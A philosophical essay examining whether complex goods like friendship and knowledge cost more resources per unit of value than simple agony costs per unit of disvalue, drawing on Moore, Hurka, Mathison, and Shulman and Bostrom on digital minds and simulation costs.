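If she gives up the limit and accepts that enough bliss would be better than the best human life, she can still say that it would take an enormous amount. Suppose she counts plain pleasure, in full lives as well as empty ones, at one hundredth of the value a hedonist would give it. Matching a life worth 50 would then take 5,000 hours of pleasure that the hedonist would value at 1 per hour. This view has no threshold and no cap, so Pummer's puzzle doesn't arise. The argument still works, because it depends only on simple pleasure having a low yield, which doesn't require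 a limit on the total.

Suppose instead that she applies the limit only to lives that lack some minimum amount of knowledge and friendship. A slight difference in friendship could then make an enormous difference to the value of a life, so her view would again be hypersensitive. This view also does little to increase the resources that good things require. If the minimum takes 1,000 units of resources per person, a civilization could provide it and then use a million units on each person's bliss. The minimum would add only 0.1% to the resources used for bliss. To avoid this, she would have to make the required minimum rise with the amount of pleasure.

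The other option is to cap what pleasure can contribute to a single life. If the first hour of bliss counts fully and the millionth barely counts, a civilization can create a million people and give each of them an hour. So the cap doesn't lower the yield of simple pleasure unless it applies to all lives taken together. It also makes the value of a million hours of bliss depend on how many people experience them. Pummer thinks caps of this kind lead to a further form of hypersensitivity, to how we divide experience into separate lives.

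### Which pluralists can accept the premise

Hurka describes another kind of pluralism, a "balancing" view on which a good counts for more, relative to the others, when a person has less of it. Someone with plenty of pleasure and hardly any knowledge would gain more from a little knowledge than from a lot more pleasure. This explains why mixed lives are usually best, but Hurka admits that a life with immense pleasure and nothing else could still, in theory, be ideal.

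The difference between these views lies mostly in how they treat pleasure by itself:

| View | Value of plain pleasure without other goods | Does it support the first premise? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pluralism | Full value | No |
| Balancing pluralism | Less, relative to goods that are missing | Only if pleasure itself loses most of its value |
| Minimum amount of other goods per life | Limited until a life has the minimum | No, if the minimum is fixed and affordable |
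| Cap on pleasure per life | Full value at first, then less | No |
| Moderate hybrid theory | Some value | Only if it is very small compared with the badness of pain |
| Flat discount on plain pleasure | A small fraction of full value | Yes, if the discount is steep |
| Radical hybrid theory | None | Yes, with a qualification |

However, a radical hybrid theory might still allow a compound good that takes few resources to produce. If great pleasure in something worthwhile is enough, a civilization could build minds that each know one law of physics and take overwhelming pleasure in it. To rule this out, the theorist has to say that the pleasure should be in proportion to its object, so that more value requires more knowledge as well as more pleasure. This would be a natural addition to Hurka's account, since he treats attitudes out of proportion to their objects as a failing in virtue.

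A theory that values only knowledge needs a similar condition, because otherwise a civilization could create value by filling memory banks with trivial facts. Hurka thinks that knowing the number of blades of grass on your lawn is worth little or nothing, which would rule out the facts that take the fewest resources to collect.

Someone who finds the experience machine repellent, thinks the loop is dull and values everything on Hurka's list could hold any of the views in the table. To find out whether she accepts the first premise, we need to ask her about simple pleasure directly. Suppose she could give a million creatures an hour of intense bliss each, with no thoughts in it and no later effects. If she thinks this would be worth nothing, she disagrees with most people, who, as Pummer points out, accept that pleasure is good in itself whatever else they value. If she thinks it would be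 half as good as a million hours of equally intense pain would be bad, then simple pleasure alone keeps her cost ratio at 2 or below, provided it takes no more energy to produce than pain. The argument has much more force for someone who thinks the bliss would be only a hundredth as good as the pain would be bad.

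## Whether the bad is simple

Someone who gives an hour of mindless bliss a hundredth of the weight of an equally intense hour of pain needs a reason for the difference. G. E. Moore thought pain was an exception among the things that matter. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he held that the consciousness of intense pain may be a great evil by itself, whereas the consciousness of pleasure, however intense, is at most a slight good. If he was right, the first two premises of the complexity argument both hold, because great value requires more than pleasure while pain alone is enough for great disvalue.

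### Moore's exception

Moore thought that almost all great goods and great evils have the same structure, in which a person is aware of an object and has an emotion toward it. The emotion is appropriate in the great goods, such as admiring something beautiful, and inappropriate in most of the great evils, such as enjoying another person's pain out of cruelty or hating something good out of envy. Pain is an exception because it needs no emotion toward an object, and what the sufferer is aware of may be "absolutely simple." But Moore thought that pain nobody felt would be no evil at all, so even the simplest agony requires whatever resources consciousness requires.

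He saw a second difference in how pleasure and pain combine with other things. Pleasure forms organic unities with other goods, adding far more to the whole than it is worth alone. Pain added to an evil state of mind makes a whole that is no worse than the sum of the two, and perhaps slightly better. If malice is worth minus 20 and a pain minus 30, a malicious person in pain comes to minus 50 or slightly better. Combining things would therefore help someone producing good much more than someone producing bad by adding pain to malice.

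Moore reached these judgments by reflection, and Mathison (2018) complains in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* that Moore did not defend them. Moore did argue that nobody may assume pleasure and pain are symmetrical just because it would make ethics tidier. Mathison agrees, and thinks both sides have to make a case.

### A world of pleasure and a world of pain

Hurka compares two worlds in *Asymmetries in Value* (2010). One contains only intense mindless pleasure, like that of the lowest castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. It may be better than nothing, but it is surely not very good. The other contains only intense physical pain, and it is vastly worse than nothing. Hurka is spelling out the intuition behind the views of Moore and of Jamie Mayerfeld, a philosopher who has written at length on suffering, and he doesn't necessarily endorse all of it.

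The comparison isn't quite fair. The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz who relies on it concedes that calling only the pleasure "mindless" biases it slightly. Readers might also recoil from Huxley's castes for reasons other than their pleasure, since the state in the novel stunts them before birth and trains them to like their work. A fairer comparison would put the same creatures, without thoughts, memories or plans, in both worlds and give them bliss in one and pain in the other. Most people would probably still find the world of pain terrible, but the world of bliss might look better than Hurka's does.

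We may also be comparing unequal intensities when we weigh pain against pleasure. Mathison thinks that humans can suffer pains far more intense than any pleasure they can feel. Mayerfeld asks us to imagine a drug that produces pleasure as intense as the pain that anesthesia prevents. Few people would think this drug as important as anesthesia, and Mayerfeld takes this as evidence that suffering is worse than equally intense happiness is good. Mathison accepts this conclusion but worries that, if nobody can picture a pleasure that intense, people who consider the example may be comparing an enormous pain with a moderate pleasure.

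Mathison therefore prefers a test that compares pains only with pains, and pleasures only with pleasures. Mayerfeld would rather live a lifetime of bleakness and low-level misery than go through 12 hours of severe torture, which suggests that the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity. Mathison doesn't find the corresponding claim about pleasure plausible, because 12 hours of euphoria would not be better than a lifetime of mild pleasure.

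This test avoids the problem of imagining equal intensities, but it doesn't quite establish that pain is worse than equally intense pleasure is good. Suppose an hour of pleasure at intensity i has a value of i, and an hour of pain at intensity i has a disvalue of i²/10. At intensity 5, the pleasure's value is 5 and the pain's disvalue is only 2.5. They balance at 10, and at 100 the pleasure's value is 100 and the pain's disvalue is 1,000. To conclude that pain always weighs more, Mathison would also need mild pleasures and pains to balance at least roughly. For an optimizer, though, the top of the scale matters most. If the resources needed rise in proportion to intensity, which they may or may not, pain at intensity 100 would produce ten times as much disvalue per unit of resources as pleasure would produce value.

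Torture is also a poor example of simple pain, since it involves terror, helplessness and another person's malice. A kidney stone would be a better example. Many people would accept a long stretch of mild discomfort to avoid 12 hours of the worst pain a kidney stone can cause, but they might not accept a bleak lifetime to avoid it.

Ordinary opinion seems to favor some asymmetry. According to *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Caviola and colleagues (2022) found that people on average wanted considerably more happiness than suffering before considering a life or population worthwhile, even when the two were equally intense. But on one question in the study, respondents were as positive about adding a happy person as they were negative about adding an unhappy one. People who want considerably more happiness than suffering might also be content with two or three times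 as much, which would only slightly reduce the value of a future with a high resource ratio. Evolution also shaped the feelings of the people making these judgments, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes the view that the best possible pleasure would be as intense as the worst possible suffering.

An evaluator can give extra weight to avoiding pain at more than one stage. Mathison defends a claim about how much pain and pleasure matter to the person who feels them. In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Woodard separates this from the question of whether equal amounts of ill-being and well-being contribute equally to moral value. Someone who thought that pain counts three times as much as pleasure in a life, and that ill-being counts twice as much as well-being morally, would give pain six times the weight of pleasure, even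 before considering the resources needed to prevent one or produce the other.

The second premise doesn't depend on any of these weights. Bentham counted a pain as exactly as bad as an equally intense pleasure is good, so he could accept that simple agony is enough for great disvalue. He would reject the first premise, because on his view simple bliss is enough for great value. Only pluralists who discount simple pleasure need the asymmetry.

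### What opposes knowledge, achievement and friendship

In *An Introduction to Ill-Being* (2014), Shelly Kagan argued that theories of well-being usually neglect what makes a life go badly. Heathwood's *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* (2022) explains Kagan's distinction between a "robust" bad, which is bad in its own right, and something that is merely worse than the alternative. In an example from Mathison, a man on his way to buy an ice cream feels such excruciating back pain that he never reaches the stand. Missing the ice cream is merely worse than eating it, but the pain is bad whatever he would otherwise have been doing. Only robust bads can make a life or a world worse than nothing, so only they count toward D.

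It is hard to say what the robust bad would be for most of the goods on a pluralist's list. Ignorance is a poor candidate for the bad opposite of knowledge. Heathwood points out that there are infinitely many truths that even the most learned person will never know, and if each of them made her life worse, everyone's life would be infinitely bad. False belief and unjustified belief are better candidates. Mathison thinks that only some of the opposites of knowledge are bad in themselves, and that autonomy has no bad opposite at all. But he argues that if achievement is good, there is an "anti-achievement" that is bad.

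| Good | Its absence | Candidates for a robust bad |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Feeling nothing | Pain |
| Knowledge | Ignorance | False belief, unjustified belief |
| Achievement | Never attempting anything | Some kinds of failure |
| Friendship | Having no friends | Hatred, betrayal |
| Autonomy | Having no control over one's life | None, in Mathison's view |

Perfectionism places the good in exercising human capacities well, and it has a general problem explaining what is bad, which Gwen Bradford discusses in *Perfectionist Bads*. A person who never uses her mind lacks something good, but a perfectionist has to say more to explain why her life could be worse than no life. Pain is the one bad that hardly anyone disputes. Heathwood notes that nausea and an itch you can't scratch are also unpleasant without being painful, so a list that names only pain is too short, and an optimizer for bad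 would have several simple states to choose from.

Kagan's distinction also applies to goods that consist of two things together. As Heathwood reports it, Kagan's general idea is that removing either one leaves only the lack of that good. Two people who spend time together without caring about each other have no friendship, but that doesn't by itself make their time together bad. So a civilization that aimed at friendship but missed one ingredient would lose value without creating disvalue, which requires an ingredient of its own, such as hatred or pain.

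Heathwood thinks desire may be an exception. On a cloudy day, you seem worse off if you want sunshine than if you don't care about the weather, although you get no sunshine either way. The unsatisfied desire therefore looks like a robust bad, rather than the mere lack that Kagan's idea would make it. Heathwood tentatively concludes that the bad thing is really aversion to something that is the case. On his view, a mind that hated darkness and lived in a dark room would be enough for disvalue. But the matching good would be equally simple. Hurka observes that a theory that values satisfied desires as such implies that people should form intense desires that can't fail, such as a desire that grass be green. Someone who holds this theory would accept the second premise and reject the first.

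Hybrid theories raise a harder problem, because a radical hybrid theory gives the first premise its best support. If nothing is good for a person except pleasure in something worthwhile, then by analogy nothing should be bad for her except pain about something bad. The pain of a burn isn't about anything, so it wouldn't be bad for her. This is hard to believe, and Mathison argues that the hybrid theory gives an implausible account of ill-being.

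A hybrid theorist could hold that pleasure is good only when it has a worthwhile object, but that pain is bad whatever its object. This would give her the asymmetry that the complexity argument depends on, but she would have to explain why pleasure must meet a condition that pain doesn't. Calling pain an exception, as Moore did, describes the difference without explaining it. We can be much more confident that a burn is bad than that pleasure needs a worthwhile object. So if she finds no explanation, she has reason to doubt her requirement for pleasure, and therefore the first premise.

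### Betrayal and the ruin of a life's work

Many people's examples of the worst evils involve much more than pain. For example, a woman learns that her closest friend has been informing on her to the secret police, or a historian watches a fire destroy the manuscript she has worked on for 40 years. Someone who thinks of evil this way may conclude that the worst things are as complex as the best, and therefore take as many resources to produce.

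Hookom's *But What Kind of Badness?* defends a related view, the "irreducible complexity of badness." Hookom uses grief to argue that a claim can be true of pain in general without being true of particular pains. A son might not want to lose his grief for his father, because it is part of his love for him. If that makes his grief less bad than an equally intense toothache, complexity has made a pain less bad. An optimizer for bad would then produce toothache rather than grief.

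The badness of a toothache might lie in a combination of features. *Pain's Evils* defends the thesis that pain is bad partly because it is both unpleasant and disliked. But these two features normally occur together, as they do in any ordinary toothache, which requires nothing like the second person and the history that friendship needs.

Complex evils can't lower D, because an optimizer for bad can ignore them and produce agony instead. Suppose agony yields 1 unit of disvalue per unit of resources. A betrayal, including the years of friendship that make it possible, takes 1,000 units and has a disvalue of 50. It yields 0.05 per unit, so the optimizer produces agony and D is still 1. If the betrayal had a disvalue of 5,000, it would yield 5 per unit and D would rise to 5. That would raise the cost ratio, while the objection was meant to show that the ratio is lower.

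The objection can succeed only if thinking about complex evils persuades us that simple agony is a minor evil. Suppose that complex goods and complex evils both yield 0.05 per unit. Simple agony and simple pleasure would each yield 1 if they counted fully. The cost ratio then depends on how much the evaluator counts each of them:

| How much simple agony counts | D | Cost ratio if simple pleasure counts for nothing | Cost ratio if simple pleasure counts as much as simple agony |
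|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| One half | 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| One tenth | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| One hundredth | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

An evaluator who gives agony one hundredth of its full weight has no reason to think that good takes more resources than bad. The same is true of an evaluator who discounts simple pleasure and simple agony equally, however large the discount.

The objector needs to show that losing a life's work is worse than all the agony the same resources could produce, not just worse than an hour of it. The historian might gladly endure an hour of agony to save her manuscript, but she would probably not accept a year. Suppose she thinks the loss is as bad as 1,000 hours of agony. Forty years contain about 234,000 waking hours. If an hour of conscious life takes the same resources whether she spends it writing or in agony, using those resources for agony could produce about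 234 times as much disvalue as the loss. An optimizer could save most of the resources by giving a new mind false memories of having written the book and then showing it a fire. That mind might feel the same despair, but it would have lost nothing real, so the remaining evil would be mostly its suffering.

It is hard to imagine agony clearly and still think it so minor that no amount of it is as bad as disgrace, in the way that some people think no number of years with a sore hangnail would be as bad as a year of agony. Hurka considers the idea that what matters most is despair about one's life as a whole, and replies that nobody would conclude from the badness of despair that intense bodily pain is a lesser evil. "Nobody" may be too strong, since some people have chosen torture over dishonor. But they may have thought that they had a duty not to betray their friends, and a person can believe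 that without thinking that the pain is a small evil.

There is also a reason to expect agony to be almost as bad in a simpler mind. Mathison describes pain as taking up more of a person's attention as it intensifies, until she can't focus on anything else. If the historian put her hand in the fire, she would stop thinking about the manuscript. A person in the worst pain may therefore experience little else, so a mind without projects or friends might suffer nearly as badly. But ecstasy also leaves little room for other thoughts, so this argument gives no reason to think that the bad is simpler than the good.

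### Agony in a simulation, alone or on a loop

Many pluralists think that bliss loses value when it rests on an illusion. L. W. Sumner's theory holds that a person's good consists in informed and autonomous happiness, but according to Mathison even Sumner accepts that physical pain is as bad on Nozick's experience machine as off it. Mathison argues that Sumner's conditions are implausible for unhappiness in general. A man might be miserable because he wrongly believes that his children despise him. If only informed unhappiness were bad for a person, his misery would not be bad for him, and telling him the truth would not relieve him of anything bad.

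Moore thought that even some complex evils remain evil when their object is imaginary. He judged cruelty equally odious whether the pain that the cruel person enjoys is real or imaginary, although he thought that hating something good is worse when the good thing exists.

Agony doesn't seem to need a memory either. Derek Parfit imagined a patient who wakes up in a hospital, unsure whether he has already had a very painful operation or is still waiting for it. He has to be conscious during the operation, and a drug then erases his memory of it. Mathison expects everyone to hope that the operation is over, even though the total pain is the same either way. In his reversed case, the procedure causes extreme happiness, and a patient who learned that it was already over would be only mildly disappointed. These reactions suggest that pain can be very bad even if nobody remembers it. But they are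 the reactions of people who can dread what is coming, so they don't show how bad pain would be for a mind that had never been able to dread anything.

Of the things simple agony might lack, dread is the most plausible. Part of what makes a serious illness terrible is not knowing whether it will end, and a mind that lives only in the present doesn't have that worry. An optimizer could make up some of the difference by adding fear, which requires much less than a human biography, since a trapped animal apparently feels it. Dying in pain also seems worse when nobody is there, as the critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz notes, but only a mind that can miss company suffers from being alone, so isolation wouldn't change a simpler mind's agony.

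Repetition seems to reduce the badness of agony less than it reduces the value of bliss. If a mind relives the same minute of burning ten billion times and forgets it each time, sparing it the last minute seems as urgent as sparing it the first. Few people would feel that the later minutes were too similar to the earlier ones to matter, but many would say this about a loop of bliss. Suppose each replay of a blissful minute is worth half as much as the one before, while every minute of agony counts fully. After 1,000 replays, the total value of the bliss is about twice that of its first minute, while the total disvalue of the agony is about 1,000 times that of its first minute.

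Some people discount repetition for another reason. They think two identical computations amount to only one experience, so running a second copy adds nothing. This view applies to agony as much as to bliss, so both optimizers would have to introduce some variety. For the one producing agony, a small change might be enough, such as moving the burn from one hand to the other.

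## Whether complexity makes value more expensive

A pluralist who accepts the argument's first two premises can still doubt the third, which holds that complex goods take more resources per unit of value than simple suffering takes per unit of disvalue. A life can take many resources because it is hard to design, requires a large mind, or depends on an elaborate world. A long description of the good mainly adds to the resources needed for design, but Chi infers energy use directly from complexity.

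### Design, running and world costs

Before a civilization can mass-produce good lives, it has to work out what a good life is and how to build a mind that can live one. It pays this design cost once. Each mind then has a running cost, which covers its hardware and energy for as long as it lives. There is also a world cost, for maintaining whatever the life depends on outside the mind, such as a landscape or a library. Suppose the design costs A and the civilization makes N lives. Running each mind costs r, maintaining each world costs w, and n minds share a world. Then:

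cost per life = A/N + r + w/n

Suppose the design were so hard that it took as many resources as running a trillion lives. A civilization that ran only a few lives would use far more resources on the design than on the lives themselves, but N could be enormous. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second (a 1 followed by 42 zeros), and gives estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ for the human brain. At the highest figure for the brain, one such computer could run 10²⁵ human minds at once, and the design would add only a ten-trillionth to the resources each life needs.

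These figures are very uncertain. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard, 2020) starts from the physical limits of computation instead. It calculates that a computer with the mass of one human brain could run 1.4 × 10²⁵ virtual brains if it used a billionth of the computing power those limits allow. That computer would do about as much computation as Bostrom's planet-sized one. But if the same hardware can run both good lives and agony, the gap between these estimates doesn't affect the ratio of resources the two require, because better hardware reduces both requirements by the same factor.

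Knutsson thought hardware for pain might take fewer resources to create than hardware for pleasure. That saving would last only if it came from manufacturing each piece, which belongs in r, and not from inventing the design.

Chi's claim that complexity translates directly into energy use fits if complexity means the number of steps a computation takes, but Yudkowsky's thesis is about the length of a description, which doesn't determine the number of steps. A program that plays perfect chess by checking every possible continuation fits on a page but would never finish. A program that contains a telephone directory with a million names is very long, yet it can find any name in about 20 comparisons. Chi offered the claim as a quick first pass, and it still needs an argument that a life of friendship and beauty takes many steps to compute.

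The commenter calebp proposed writing one program that simulates two robots people would recognize as friends and another that simulates two enemies, then comparing the programs' lengths. He didn't expect the friends to be much more complicated. Even if the friends' program were ten times as long, it might take no more energy to run.

A long description takes up memory wherever a mind has to store it. Bostrom reports the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could hold up to about 10³¹ bits, which is a physical limit rather than a forecast. A description of 10¹⁵ bits would use one part in 10¹⁶ of that capacity, and many minds could read the same stored copy.

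### Richer minds

A mind that can write history or understand a friend presumably needs more hardware than one that can only feel pain. Whether good therefore takes more resources per unit of value depends on how much value the extra hardware makes possible. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider how welfare might scale with the size of a mind. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind uses, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would be better. They think it would be a somewhat suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient, although less surprising on a theory that ties well-being to human nature.

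Suppose that complex goods require a mind that uses at least 1,000 times the resources of the smallest mind that can suffer, and that a mind's capacity for welfare, good or bad, is proportional to the resources it uses raised to some power. If the power is 0.8, the larger mind has about 250 times the capacity of the smaller one, or a quarter as much per unit of resources. This multiplies the cost ratio by 4, because only someone producing agony can use the smallest minds. If the power is 1.2, the larger mind has about 4,000 times the capacity, or four times as much per unit. Both producers then want the largest minds they can build, so the minimum size for complex goods makes no difference. Nobody knows what the power is, or whether it is the same for good and bad.

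The minimum might also be smaller than we'd guess from human brains. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of the cortex processes high-resolution visual information, yet people who are blind or have blurry vision seem just as aware as anyone else. They suggest that friendship might reduce to a few basic parts, such as loyalty, mutual understanding and a history of interactions, which a designer could reassemble in the most efficient form. The resulting minds could perhaps have more friends, and deeper and longer friendships, than humans can. Shulman and Bostrom also imagine digital "super-achievers" who pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation or getting distracted.

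A skeptic could reply that a friendship without shared meals or idle afternoons lacks something essential. If so, the good requires more constituents together than Shulman and Bostrom list. But to show that it takes much more computation, she would have to add a constituent that itself takes a lot, and an idle afternoon probably doesn't.

Running costs today are a poor guide either way. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case where the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes them for conflating the claim that a digital mind could get more well-being from resources than a human can with the claim that there could be far more digital minds than humans. For an evaluator who adds up value across lives, H is the same whether a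 million units of resources go to a million lives worth 1 each or to one life worth a million. The objection matters more to someone who thinks that modest lives don't add up to great value.

Conjunctive goods could also take more resources to produce because they are easier to interrupt. Suppose a good life requires 1,000 things to work at once, and each fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. All of them would work together only about 0.004% of the time, so each good hour would take about 23,000 times the resources it would if nothing failed. If each failed only one hundred-thousandth of the time, they would all work together 99% of the time, and failures would increase the resources needed by only about 1%. A civilization that could build minds could probably make their parts very reliable, but the added reliability would itself take resources.

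### Lives that may not be copied

Designing digital minds takes few resources partly because software is easy to copy exactly. Some evaluators would object that copies of one admirable life add little or nothing to the value of the original. Shulman and Bostrom allow that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind would be a new person or another instance of the same one. If each life has to be different and needs its own design, A becomes part of the cost of every life, and Chi's inference looks much stronger.

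A civilization could create many different lives from one general design. It could start many minds from the same template, vary their temperaments at random, and let them live in places where different things happen. Children likewise turn out differently because they have different genes and different experiences, without their parents planning each life. *No Easy Eutopia* raises a separate worry about variety. According to the paper's summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, the tradeoff between similarity and diversity is one of many things that future people could get wrong. A mistake here would lower the value they achieved, even if variety itself took almost no extra resources.

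A stricter evaluator might insist that people remember only things that really happened to them. The civilization then couldn't create adults with invented pasts, whereas someone producing agony could start with a mind already in pain. Suppose each person needs a 20-year childhood before 60 years of adult life. Even if the childhood had no value, it would raise the resources needed per adult year by only a third, or by 2% if adult life lasted 1,000 years.

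### Whether good states are more ordered

Gwern suggested in a comment on *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* that pleasure may be a more ordered state than pain and therefore take more energy. Gwern also argued from neuroscience that pleasure seems hard to induce, while stimulating the nerves in someone's skin or limbs easily produces horrific pain.

Shulman's answer that artificial minds need not copy the way evolution used pain also applies to this evidence. Damage is easy to detect at a particular spot, from pressure or heat, so it was useful for certain nerves to connect directly to pain. What is good for an animal is harder to identify, so its connection to pleasure is less direct.

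This answer seems right for artificial minds. A machine that produces agony is highly ordered. If we scrambled its memory at random, it would almost certainly feel nothing, and the same is true of a machine that produces bliss. Both need power, cooling and error correction.

A commenter in the same thread replied by asking whether the minds are isolated from the outside universe or connected to it. If a mind has preferences about the universe and accurate information about it, satisfying those preferences means arranging the universe as the mind wants. The commenter claimed that satisfying any preferences we would care about requires an ordered universe, not one that has decayed into a uniform hot soup. This has little bearing on bare pleasure, but it applies to a pluralist who thinks that knowledge, achievement and love require more than the feeling of having them.

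Preferences about the outside world can still take few resources to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least 14 stars, which the universe already has. A pluralist would probably call this preference unreasonable and see no value in satisfying it. But a single object can also satisfy many minds that want something worthwhile. If a million people want an ancient forest to survive, one forest is enough for all of them. The rejoinder therefore gives a pluralist reason to expect a large world cost, but is little evidence about the cost per life.

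### Real friends and a real world

Gloor makes the best attempt to explain why creating complex value might continue to take a lot of resources. He argues that a utopia of authentic relationships presumably can't pack its minds as tightly as a dystopia can. He adds that the opposites of freedom, autonomy and contact with reality are easier to implement and combine. A prisoner's world can be repetitive, lonely and without options all at once, and each of these reduces the work of building it.

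Unlike scenery, real friends have lives that count, so adding them doesn't raise the computing needed per life. If a woman has ten real friends and each mind takes 1 unit of computing, the 11 lives take 1 unit each, apart from the surroundings. If she instead lived in a private simulation with ten convincing puppets, each taking half as much computing as a mind, her life would take 6 units and would be the only one that counted. Real friends could therefore require less computing per life than puppets. They would still require at least as much per life as a mind alone in agony, which needs neither friends nor puppets.

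Room to live in doesn't have to use much space in a computer either. Gloor says it doesn't seem to matter whether the world is virtual. In a virtual world, an empty plain between two towns takes very little computing while nobody is crossing it. Minds that talk to each other would even do better on hardware that is close together, because signals take time to travel.

An evaluator who insists on a physical world needs far more resources. By the figures Bostrom uses, a large planet turned into a computer could support 10²⁵ minds. If ten billion people lived on the planet instead, each would use up mass that could have supported 10¹⁵ minds. Digital people elsewhere could be in contact with something real by observing a single intact planet through cameras and instruments. But if every good life required its own share of an intact planet, the third premise would be very hard to deny.

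Bostrom expects most of the computing for a virtual world to go into the minds. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* he considers whether we could be living in one, so he asks what it would take to keep simulated people from noticing anything odd. A simulator could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, represent distant stars very roughly, and fill in what an electron microscope shows only when somebody looked. The version published in 2003, *Are you living in a computer simulation*, adds that human senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second, so simulating everything people sense would take negligible computing compared with simulating the activity of the cortex. Bostrom's 2001 estimate for simulating all of human history is between 10³² and 10³⁵ operations, which the planet-sized computer he describes could perform in a ten-millionth of a second or less.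 *Simulation Inferences* quotes a range from him that is ten times higher, which doesn't affect the point.

A commenter under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* argues that in a simulated utopia, the sentient minds would take a lot of computing but their surroundings would take relatively little, because nobody would waste resources on irrelevant molecules when the minds would be just as satisfied without them. The commenter imagines people living in their own fantasy realms, perhaps with some overlap to save resources.

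Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard think Bostrom underestimates the computing needed to simulate a person's environment. The number of bits that reach our senses measures the size of the output, not the work needed to find the correct output. They compare estimating that work from the number of bits to saying that chess must be easy to solve because it has only three possible results. They define C_Env as the computing needed for a person's environment divided by the computing needed for her mind, so each simulated person takes 1 + C_Env times as much computing as her mind alone. If the simulators choose simple laws of physics, as they might for a world meant for games or tourism, C_Env can be low. If they simulate physics like ours down to the microscopic level, C_Env is so large that even a very advanced civilization couldn't simulate many people.

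*Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) estimates that simulating every atom in the observable universe at normal speed may take more than 10⁸⁰ operations per second, compared with 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ for one human mind. If 10²⁵ minds shared this universe, simulating each one's share of it would still take at least 10³⁵ times as much computation as simulating the mind itself.

A good life is unlikely to require anything close to that. Bostrom's simulators have to fool people, and he suggests that they could edit the brains of anyone who noticed an error, or rewind a few seconds and try again. Someone who values contact with reality could hardly accept a utopia maintained this way. But its inhabitants could know that they live in a simulation with simple physics, so nobody would have to hide the gaps from them. They could still study the physics of the outside universe through instruments.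 If the program always generated a valley from the same rule, they and their friends might even find the same valley on every visit. Satisfying an evaluator who thinks the valley has to go on existing in full detail while nobody is there would take much more computation.

What people do in a world can also increase the computation it requires. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard point out that if simulated people run computers, the simulator has to perform those computations too. If each person uses as much computing as a million minds, the world requires at least a million times as much computing as the minds in it. A pluralist whose best achievements involve computing on that scale has a reason to expect a low H. She can reduce the computation by letting many people share in one discovery, though she may think each of them then achieves less.

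### A worked example

Suppose that a mind costs 1 unit to run and its world costs 1,000, and that by now the cost of design is negligible. If n minds share the world, each life costs 1 + 1,000/n. Suppose also that the smallest process capable of agony costs 0.001 units for the same length of time and needs no world at all. The good life then has to be much more valuable than the agony is bad if both are to yield the same amount per unit of resources:

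| Minds sharing the world | Cost per life | How many times the agony's disvalue a life must be worth | The same, if agony takes a full mind costing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,001 | 1,001,000 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 101 | 101,000 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.001 | 1,001 | 1.001 |

With a thousand people in the world, a life takes 2 units of resources, and the cost ratio is 1 only if the life is worth 2,000 times as much as the agony is bad. If it is worth 100 times as much, the ratio is 20. If it is worth 10,000 times as much, the ratio is one fifth, so good takes fewer resources than bad.

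Sharing makes such a large difference because the example assumes that a world takes the same number of units however many people live in it. Some surroundings would have to grow with the population, since each person needs a home and something to do. If those added 3 units per person, each life would take about 4 units even with a million people sharing everything else. Gloor's point about packing amounts to claiming that n has to stay small or that each new person needs a lot of additional world. With ten people in each world, a life takes 101 units.

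The figure of 1 for the mind is a choice of units, but the other inputs are guesses. No one has measured how many resources a world worth living in would need, how many people could share it, how small a process can be and still suffer, or how an hour of such a life compares with an hour of agony. The figure of 0.001 might be far too high. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness, when stated precisely enough to apply to computers, seem to imply that extremely minimal systems could be conscious.

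It is less clear that agony in such a small system would be as bad as agony in a human. Suppose that an hour of agony in a full mind is ten times as bad as an hour of the good life is good, and that a thousand people share a world. If the tiny process suffers as badly as the full mind, the cost ratio is 20,000. If its suffering matters only a thousandth as much, in proportion to the resources it uses, the cost ratio is 20. The cost ratio can therefore change a thousandfold depending on how much suffering fits into the smallest process, while having a million people share the world instead of a thousand only halves it.

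## The reply from hedonism

If pleasure is the only thing good in itself, a mind in bliss needs no library or landscape, and a hedonist can ignore how many people could share one. A civilization can then create great value without creating anything complex. The argument's first premise is false on this view, and the resources that friendship and achievement require have no effect on H. But hedonism alone doesn't make the cost ratio 1. If simple bliss took 100 times as much energy as an equal amount of simple agony, a hedonist would have a cost ratio of 100 even though neither state is complex.

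### Why H might equal D

Shulman's case for equality in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* starts with the conditions a mind must meet for its feelings to matter. Shulman argues that if pain counts fully only when the sufferer can reflect on it, remember it and act because of it, then pleasure has to meet similar conditions, which require similar hardware. If the capacity for reflection made a mind ten times as large, H and D would each fall to a tenth of their value, and their ratio wouldn't change. This argument works only for someone who applies the same conditions to both, so it doesn't work for a pluralist who requires pleasure, but not pain, to have a worthwhile object.

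Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, observes that most of us can't name any emotional event for which we would accept torture of equal length. This seems to count against Shulman, who explains it by noting that an animal that dies loses all its future offspring at once, while one mating gains it at most a small fraction of that number. An animal that can expect ten more offspring loses all ten if it dies, but gains only half an offspring, on average, from a mating that succeeds half the time. If its feelings were proportional to these stakes, a deadly injury would be 20 times as painful as mating was pleasurable. Someone designing hedonium is not bound by these stakes and can make the pleasure as strong as the hardware allows.

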